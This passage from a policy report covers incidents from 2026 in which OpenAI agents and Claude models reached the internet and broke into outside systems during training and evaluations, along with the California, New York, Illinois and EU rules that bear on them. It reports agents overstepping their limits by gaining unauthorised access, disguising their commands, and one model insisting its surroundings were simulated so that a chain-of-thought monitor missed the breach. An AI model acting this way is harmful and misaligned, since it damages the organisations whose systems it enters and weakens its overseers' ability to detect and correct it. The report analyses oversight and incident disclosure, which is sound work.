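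OpenAI also excluded from the investigation's scope the earlier incidents in training, the agents' activity after 13 July, the quality of its safeguards and its response. The investigators could not run the main research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. According to The Decoder, METR believes a thorough investigation needs access to every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and a way to search the training data. In this case, the investigators had the interviews and most of the relevant transcripts.

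OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report before publication. It allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the chains of thought, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also admitted that knowing the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their editorial decisions, but they stood by their findings.

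They confirmed a lot about what the agents did, but could not confirm what OpenAI's employees did. The account of who saw which warning, and why nobody stopped the tests, comes only from OpenAI.

### How Anthropic found its own breaches

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own evaluation transcripts. On 30 July it disclosed, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs and found the three incidents in six of them, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026).

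All three incidents happened in evaluations run with Irregular, an outside testing company. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access.

Reviewing only a sample of runs can miss rare breaches like those in the six runs. If Anthropic had checked a random 5% of the 141,006 runs, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been about 26% (1 − 0.95⁶), so even a reviewer who recognised every breach would probably have seen none. But Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so it could search them all once it had a reason to.

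That reason came from a competitor. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, and 21 colleagues asked Anthropic on 10 August to publish the logs and explain why neither it nor Irregular had noticed the breaches. Anthropic replied on 24 August without releasing the logs. In a second letter, Casar complained that nothing in the reply suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents, and asked again whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reading them. These are good questions, because when a partner runs the test, each company may assume the other is monitoring it.

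In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its July search had missed. The set contained a fourth breach, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. People spending five minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed about 380 working years, so a company that logs everything has little choice but to let AI do most of the reading.

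Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read chains of thought would have caught the three incidents from the July disclosure. They missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. This is a problem for "eyes on everything", since a monitor can read a log and still miss the incident. Anthropic's live blocking monitors did catch this behaviour reliably, which is a reason to use several kinds of monitor.

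Anthropic had made a similar mistake. In July it attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures and wrote that Claude appeared to have believed it was in a simulation. The company later reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, examined the models' internal activity, and concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It could correct its account only because it still had the transcripts and the models. It has since published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can test its interpretation of that case.

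Anthropic also agreed to an investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. These terms are broader than those OpenAI gave for the Hugging Face investigation.

### From event to disclosure

In another case, an AI agent accessed an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. The access was discovered in August, and the Australian government was notified on 10 September, 84 days after it occurred.

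The table gives a range of days where only the month of an event or discovery is public.

| Incident | Event | Discovery | Notice to outsiders | Days to discovery | Days from discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet during training | By 26 May | About 26 May | Public by 26 August | About 0 | Up to 92 |
| OpenAI agents take over an internal software service | 26 June | 5 July, after an alert on 27 June | Software's maker, 6 July | 9 | 1 |
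| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | Hugging Face, 20 July; public, 21 July | 8 | 1 to 2 |
| Claude breach, earliest of the three disclosed in July | April | 23–30 July | Public, 30 July | 84–120 | At most 7 |
| Claude breach, found later | January | August | Public by 9 September | 182–242 | Up to 39 |
| Agent accesses the Medicare portal | 18 June | August | Australian government, 10 September | 44–74 | 10–40 |

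The January breach is the best argument for keeping agent logs for a long time. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, the minimum retention period it sets for customers' prompts on its most capable models, it would have lost the evidence of the January and April breaches months before it looked. Six months might not have been long enough for the January breach, but a year would have covered every case in the table. The main drawbacks are the storage needed and the risk of theft, since a central archive of a lab's research would be very valuable to a competitor or a spy.

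The retained logs were of no use until someone read them. Once Anthropic started looking, it found and disclosed the first three breaches within a week, so nearly all of the delay came before the search, and it could have run the same search in May. Scheduled searches of all transcripts would address this problem. In OpenAI's first case, a team saw the agents on the internet almost immediately, but the information did not lead to a decision. That failure calls for clear rules about who must be told of an alert and who must stop the work.

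Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises in its policies to make violations public. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that European reporting rules might not cover the internal research model that did most of the hacking in that breach. Some American states now set deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would have done little to shorten the longest delays in the table. A company that rarely reads its logs will find few incidents to report. For the organisation whose systems an agent has entered, the days before discovery matter as much as the days after, because its stolen passwords may still work and it doesn't know to change them. A reporting rule therefore also needs to require companies to check their logs, for example by searching every transcript from a test with hacking tools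 within a week.

A company can warn affected organisations and publish the basic facts within days of discovery, then correct its explanation later, as Anthropic did. Anthropic published its first account quickly, but missed a breach and relied too heavily on the models' own explanations. That is a reason to allow some time, but the affected organisations did not need to know what Claude believed before they could secure their systems.

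## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and turned some of the companies' promises into legal duties. The state can now fine a large developer that fails to comply with its own safety framework. But the developer still writes the framework, and Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate one to comply with the law. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will require independent audits under SB 315 from 2028.

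### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers," meaning covered companies that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The law covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does.

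A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of internal use. But the law doesn't set a minimum standard for any of them. If a company writes that it "may consult outside experts where appropriate", it has described its approach to outside assessment, and it will comply whether or not it ever consults anyone.

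| Duty | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yearly review; material changes and reasons published within 30 days | The public, with redactions |
| Report on a new or substantially modified model | By the day of release | The public, with redactions |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | California's Office of Emergency Services |
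| Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| Incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovering that risk | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

A company has 30 days after changing its framework to explain the change, so it can loosen the framework before giving its reasons. Requiring reasons at all is still an improvement on some of the voluntary policies. A company must publish a report on a new model only when it gives outsiders access to the model for ordinary use, so it never has to publish this report for a model it keeps internal.

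The law also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about their compliance with their frameworks. A statement is exempt if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. SB 53 sets no other retention period, so a developer that must keep the full text of a risk assessment for five years could delete the agent logs behind it after a month.

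### Which incidents count

The reporting deadlines apply to "critical safety incidents", which the law defines narrowly as harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, or unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes death or bodily injury. Someone could therefore steal a frontier model's weights without creating a duty to report under this section, as long as the theft caused no death or injury.

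An incident also occurs, even without injury, when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The law exempts such behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

This definition mattered in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later added that the law was not meant to require a report for every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

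Snow was probably right about the injury-based definitions, but less clearly right about the one covering deception. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to test hacking, not to tempt agents into deceiving OpenAI, so the exemption arguably did not apply. Sixteen days after Snow spoke, the investigators from METR and Redwood Research reported that some agents had disguised their commands. The examples they found were minor, so a court might still decide that the agents' deception did not show materially increased catastrophic risk.

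A law meant to give the state early warning should probably cover an incident like this one, however the current text is read. The deadlines also start only when a company discovers an incident, and SB 53 does not require it to search its logs. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders cannot check compliance by requesting them. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals each year from 2027.

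### Protection for employees who speak up

California's SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop them from telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or retaliate against them for doing so. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists, but doesn't have to be right.

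Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any who are accused in the report.

The rules of proof in SB 53's whistleblower section favour the employee. Suppose a company dismisses a safety researcher a month after she contacts the Attorney General. She has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. Then the company has to show by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can bring the case herself, ask the court for a temporary order and recover her legal fees if she wins. This makes the section easier to enforce than the rest of the law, where only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty.

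An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety incidents is not a covered employee, although California's general whistleblower law may protect them. The section also does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper.

### The document the law binds

A large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" can face a penalty. OpenAI identifies its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, as its framework for this purpose. In it, OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

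| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (compliance) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident |
| Critical cyber ability | Halt development until OpenAI specifies a Critical standard | A matching top tier, but no rule to halt |
| Internal use | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale use of models with High cyber ability | Covered "in some cases", for risks from evading oversight |
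| Careless competitor | OpenAI may relax its requirements but must acknowledge this publicly | No corresponding promise |
| Harmful manipulation | Not a tracked category | Covered, with an "exploratory" approach |
| Material changes | Chief executive can approve | Presented to a board committee and published with reasons within 30 days |

The compliance framework is broader in some respects. Under it, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures sufficiently minimize that risk. But the strongest promises about development and internal use appear only in the voluntary document. OpenAI also mentions that it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule this out. This describes past practice, so it did not clearly oblige OpenAI to place Astra in the top tier in August, when the company could not rule out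 Critical ability.

California might still have a way to enforce the Preparedness Framework. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, which also describes the voluntary Preparedness Framework fairly well. OpenAI writes that its compliance document and the Preparedness Framework together describe its practices, and it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of its deployment governance. The Attorney General could argue that both documents are binding. OpenAI would answer that the law calls for one framework and that it has named the compliance document as that framework. OpenAI probably has the better argument for promises that the compliance document never mentions.

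SB 53's ban on false statements is broader because it covers any statement about managing catastrophic risk. If OpenAI falsely announced that it had applied a safeguard from the voluntary policy, the announcement could violate SB 53 even if failing to apply the safeguard did not.

### Anthropic's framework and internal deployment

Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish such a plan. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, loss of control and the company's response to incidents.

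Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, complained in October 2026 that Anthropic's framework "contains no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". SB 53 requires the framework to describe how Anthropic manages the risks of internal use, so a framework that omitted the subject completely would not comply. But Anthropic could comply by describing its current practice without promising to continue it, and Calvin objects to the lack of a promise.

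Dario Amodei's reply gives some support to Calvin's description, because it offers a reason for having few binding provisions without disputing that there are few. As thezvi summarises it, Amodei defended the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility. He also pointed out that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

If Calvin is right, several promises about internal models exist only in the Responsible Scaling Policy. They include publishing a risk analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model is significantly riskier, and the duties in Appendix A to delay development. Anthropic could then drop those promises without breaking its legally binding framework.

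SB 53 would still impose some duties on Anthropic's internal use of models, whatever its framework contains. The company must send the state summaries of its risk assessments, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements. But none of these duties would stop it from using a dangerous model internally. Calvin's criticism is therefore sound if the framework is meant to restrain the company, but weaker if it is meant to inform the state.

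### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Within weeks of the duty to comply taking effect, a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. The coding model, released in February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity.

The dispute was about a clause in the Preparedness Framework, since the compliance framework of May did not yet exist. The clause requires safeguards against misalignment before a model with High cyber ability is deployed internally at large scale. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI did not believe that the model had this ability, and said it was confident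 that it had complied with the law.

The Midas Project had the better reading of the clause, which contained no condition about how long a model can work alone. OpenAI's reading makes sense as policy, because a misaligned model that is good at hacking but loses track of its task after a few steps is less dangerous than one that can work alone for days. But if a developer could add an unwritten condition after releasing a model, the duty to comply with its framework would constrain it very little.

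The good-faith exception would not necessarily have protected OpenAI either. It applies to the ban on misleading statements, so it could excuse OpenAI's claim to have complied if OpenAI sincerely believed its own reading. The separate duty to comply with the framework has no such exception, though the Attorney General could consider good faith when judging how severe a violation was.

The Midas Project could not take OpenAI to court under SB 53, and the complaint appears to have ended without a penalty or a public ruling. The same complaint would be harder to make today because the compliance framework requires only "appropriate" measures that OpenAI tailors to the model, not misalignment safeguards at any particular level of cyber ability.

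### Enforcement so far

California has investigated OpenAI, but apparently no court had imposed a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident and a wider inquiry into cybersecurity risks at OpenAI. It refers to companies' compliance with California laws but does not name SB 53. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

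Attorney General Rob Bonta also said his office was looking "very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). In November, he sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading the public about its safeguards. The allegation resembles what SB 53 bans, but California can also pursue deceptive business practices under older, general laws. The state is asking the court to order changes at OpenAI, whereas SB 53's remedy for misleading statements is a civil penalty. The case therefore seems to depend at least partly on other law, and a victory for the state would not necessarily settle what SB 53 requires.

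### A fine worth twelve minutes of revenue

Penalties depend on severity, up to a maximum of $1 million per violation. Anthropic's prospectus reportedly shows revenue of $33.24 billion for nine months, or about $122 million a day. At that rate, the company would take in the maximum fine for one violation in about 12 minutes.

The maximum fine is 0.003% of Anthropic's nine-month revenue, equivalent to $1.50 for a person who earned $50,000 over the same period.

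SB 53 does not specify whether a company that runs a model for 60 days without a promised safeguard has committed one violation or 60. Even if a court counted 60, the maximum fines would total about half a day's revenue, and a company could easily gain more than that by releasing a model on time.

Late amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Even $10 million would have been only two hours of Anthropic's revenue. A finding that a company broke the law could do more damage than the fine, because customers and investors would learn of it, but someone would first have to establish that a violation took place.

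### What the state can verify

Some violations would be easy to prove, because the state can see whether a company published a framework, whether the framework covers all ten subjects, and whether a model's report appeared by the day of release. Checking whether the risk assessment was honest, or whether the company applied its safeguards to internal agents, requires evidence that the company holds.

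Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to generate that evidence while the technology is changing too fast for detailed rules. They call it a first step, and write that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also identify choices that will shape the law in practice, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming reports. Their report discloses that three contributors have since moved, one each to the Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI.

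Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives summaries written by the companies. The law does not give it a right to test a model, enter a company's premises or read its logs. The Attorney General can demand more by subpoena, but he needs some reason to investigate. He subpoenaed OpenAI because of an attack that had already become public.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argued that without robust third-party verification, the state would probably enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that the bill would have covered the Hugging Face incident.

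California has since begun to regulate the auditors. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state, avoid conflicts of interest and keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-recognised verification organisations. Neither law requires AI developers to hire an auditor, although an audit can help reduce a developer's legal liability.

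Newsom went further in recommendations he released on 18 November. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident. The state could cap the use of AI to build its own successors and, in an emergency, order an immediate shutdown. These proposals would address the main gaps in SB 53, but they need legislation.

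### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Anthropic takes in about $3 million in revenue every 35 minutes. The office may matter more than the fines, because officials who read these reports all year should become better at noticing what is missing.

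Illinois will require developers to have annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to *United States*, a summary of the emerging rules by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. California's law has no such requirement. An auditor could compare a company's records with its framework before any scandal or whistleblower report.

Such an audit is more useful when the framework makes specific promises. If a company promises to "apply appropriate safeguards to internal models", an auditor can confirm only that it applied some safeguards and that an executive judged them appropriate. If the company promises to monitor every agent session and review alerts within an hour, the auditor can sample sessions and calculate how often it did so. Audits could therefore give companies another reason to keep their compliance frameworks vague, unless regulators also require more detail.

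John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, compares the three laws. He finds that all of them are built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. He calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute partly supports him. Without a published framework, nobody could have identified the missing safeguards, but publication did not settle whether OpenAI had to apply them.

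### The case against state regulation

Many critics of these laws accept that AI needs rules but want Congress to write them. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono argues that a patchwork of state laws is costly, confusing and self-defeating, and that a federal framework must replace it. The economist Patrick McLaughlin, in the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), compares fifty sets of state rules to the tolls that medieval German rulers charged on the Rhine, where each toll might be bearable but ships had to stop for all of them.

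Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, similarly warns that states may define AI products differently and that the costs could fall most heavily on smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

These arguments are stronger for AI regulation in general than for the frontier laws. A small business would rarely train a model with 10^26 operations, and most of SB 53 applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A company that must report to one state within 72 hours and to another within 15 days can send both the same report within 72 hours. The costs would rise if many more states passed laws with conflicting definitions, or if each required its own audit.

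A better argument for federal control is that a catastrophe caused by a model would not stop at a state border, and the federal government has intelligence agencies and weapons experts that California lacks. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who opposes broad federal pre-emption, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But this argument supports passing a good federal law more than it supports removing the state laws before Congress has passed one.

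### How Congress could displace the state laws

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. It also lets developers meet its incident-reporting requirements by following a federal standard that the Office of Emergency Services has designated as at least substantially equivalent. If a developer chooses this option, breaking the federal standard counts as a violation of SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) notes that New York and Illinois have similar provisions. This approach reduces duplicate paperwork while the state keeps its power to enforce.

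The leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could go much further. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), it would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers to report incidents, undergo outside audits or be open about risks. Such duties are the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The quoted words leave unclear whether an obligation already in force would count as new. If it would, the bill could stop Illinois' audits, which have not yet started.

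One of its sponsors, the Democratic representative Lori Trahan, proposed a different approach, "floor preemption", on 19 November. The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave in place those that protect the public more. Illinois' audit requirement would probably survive if the federal law required no audits. Other comparisons would be harder. If a state law had a shorter reporting deadline but a narrower definition of an incident, someone would have to decide whether it was more protective overall.

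Fiefia also criticised a three-year pre-emption clause in the proposed Frontier AI Act, calling three years "a lifetime in AI". SB 53 is a fair example of the problem. Less than eleven months after Newsom signed it, a state official told legislators that the year's best-known AI security breach fell below the law's reporting threshold.

Anthropic drafted its own bill, which leaked in autumn 2026. thezvi describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others, but doubts it would be better than passing nothing because it would displace so much state law. Calvin objected that it seemed intended to stop states from blocking dangerous AI deployments. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

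President Trump has tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Despite the order, California's SB 53 remains in force unless a court blocks it, Congress overrides it or the state changes it.

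## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act lets its regulator test AI models itself, a power California lacks. The regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose large fines. By early December it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins but had not opened formal proceedings.

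### From the Act to the Code

The Act gives every provider of a general-purpose AI model basic duties. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists technical documentation, information for companies that build the model into their products, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The Act classes the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm, as having "systemic risk". Their providers must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the models from cyberattack, and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

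The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Models on the market before then generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google launched in March 2025, therefore has extra time, but GPT-6 Astra does not.

The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the European Commission. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Safety and Security chapter, which covers only models with systemic risk. A company that signs the Code can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code. In return, the Commission promises less paperwork and more legal certainty (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

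Following the Code gives a company only limited certainty, because doing so is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", as Samwald and colleagues note. The Commission could in principle find that a company had followed every measure and still broken the Act. A company that departs from the Code has not necessarily broken the law, but it has lost its easiest defence.

### What a signatory must write

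A signatory must write a Safety and Security Framework, the Code's version of a risk policy. For each of the main risks, the framework must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. These risks include harmful manipulation, which OpenAI covers only in its Frontier Governance Framework. The company must describe the safeguards each tier requires and estimate when one of its models will reach a new tier. It must explain who is responsible for each risk and whether outsiders, such as governments, influence its decisions to go ahead with a model.

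The company must review its framework at least once a year, and sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests that its risks are unacceptable. The Code requires the review to record every time the company failed to follow the framework, and why. Anthropic volunteered such a list for its first year. The company must give the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. It doesn't have to send the list of failures automatically, though the AI Office can ask for it.

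The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, also allows a signatory to develop, sell or use a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for weaknesses in its tests and safeguards. This rule covers internal use. Unlike the voluntary policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, it has no exception for when competitors are careless. The company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk and could choose lenient ones, but it has to justify them to a regulator that can disagree.

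### The Model Report

Before putting a model on the EU market, a signatory must also prepare a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, state the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and include all the test results that matter for understanding the risks. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the signatory must provide more if the AI Office asks. Random sampling is a useful check because a company could otherwise choose flattering examples.

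The company must also describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models in that work. Anthropic defended the redactions in METR's study by arguing that the details would help competitors. That argument is a much weaker reason to withhold details from a regulator, which has a duty to keep them confidential. The Code allows redactions in a Model Report only if national security law requires them.

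A company normally sends the AI Office the report by the day of release. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, it can accept the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as the company promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. A company must generally update the report on its most capable models every six months.

### When independent evaluators must test a model

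A signatory needs qualified independent evaluators for every model with systemic risk, unless it has shown that the model is as safe as a suitable reference model or it cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts (Future of Life Institute, 2025). It must justify either exception in the Model Report. The signatory should give evaluators adequate access, which can include access to the model's internal activity, its chain of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards.

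This rule is stronger than those in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own policies, which make outside scrutiny optional in most cases. Its weak point is the phrase "reasonable efforts". There are few qualified evaluators, and they might all decline if a company offered them two days with a restricted version of the model.

The Code also requires companies to give independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, unless the model counts as similarly safe. A company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow rules on security and disclosure, and it generally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. METR had less freedom in its studies of Anthropic and OpenAI, but this part of the Code covers testing of models on the market, so it is unclear whether it would have changed METR's terms.

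### Serious incidents and how long to keep the evidence

How long a company has to file its first report on a serious incident depends on the harm. The period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it.

| Harm to which the model led, directly or indirectly | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|
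| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Unlike California's law, the Code covers a serious theft of weights even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, so under the five-day rule its first report would have been due by 25 July.

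Like California's, these deadlines start late if a company is slow to read its logs. Samwald and colleagues warn that evidence may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of an incident, so they call for companies to track relevant information beforehand. But the Code doesn't specify how often a company must search its logs.

Signatories must keep their incident documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. This rule would preserve the record of a known breach, but it does not clearly cover ordinary agent logs or customers' prompts that nobody has yet connected to a breach. An investigator may later need those logs and prompts.

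### Who signed, and what it changes

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral are among the companies that signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Meta refused to sign. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, Euronews (2025) reported. The first list of signatories included no Chinese companies, according to TechInformed.

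The Act applies to all of these companies, so Meta has the same duties even though it refused to sign the Code. It has to show that it assesses and reduces systemic risk without relying on a method that the Commission has already called adequate. xAI has to do the same for its transparency and copyright duties.

xAI accepted the same safety standard as OpenAI and Anthropic. The Code requires measurable tiers, but xAI's June 2026 policy leaves its tiers undefined, so the policy looks inadequate. xAI may have given the AI Office a fuller document, since the Code lets companies publish only a summary. If it has not, the AI Office has a specific defect to pursue and stronger grounds for action than anyone had when xAI missed its Seoul deadline.

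### What the regulator can demand

According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office can require a provider to hand over documents and other information needed to show compliance. If that isn't enough, it can evaluate the model, order corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

A reader of a system card can check whether it is consistent and appeared on time, but has to trust the company about the tests. The AI Office could ask for the transcripts behind a claim, then run the model itself to check the results. It could also ask about things the company chose not to mention. A false or incomplete answer can lead to a fine. The public may learn little, because the AI Office must keep confidential information secret, so outsiders will have to trust the regulator instead of the company.

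The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For larger companies, the maximum is about 11 days' revenue, far more than California can impose for one violation. For Anthropic, 3% of nine months' revenue would be about $1 billion.

An order to withdraw a model could cost even more. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) quotes Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, who expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year.

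The AI Office also accepts anonymous reports from people who work with AI providers and complaints from businesses that build products on someone else's model. Both could help it decide which documents to demand. It will need the help, because Agence Europe reported before enforcement began that only 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 safety staff.

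### From questions to a possible case

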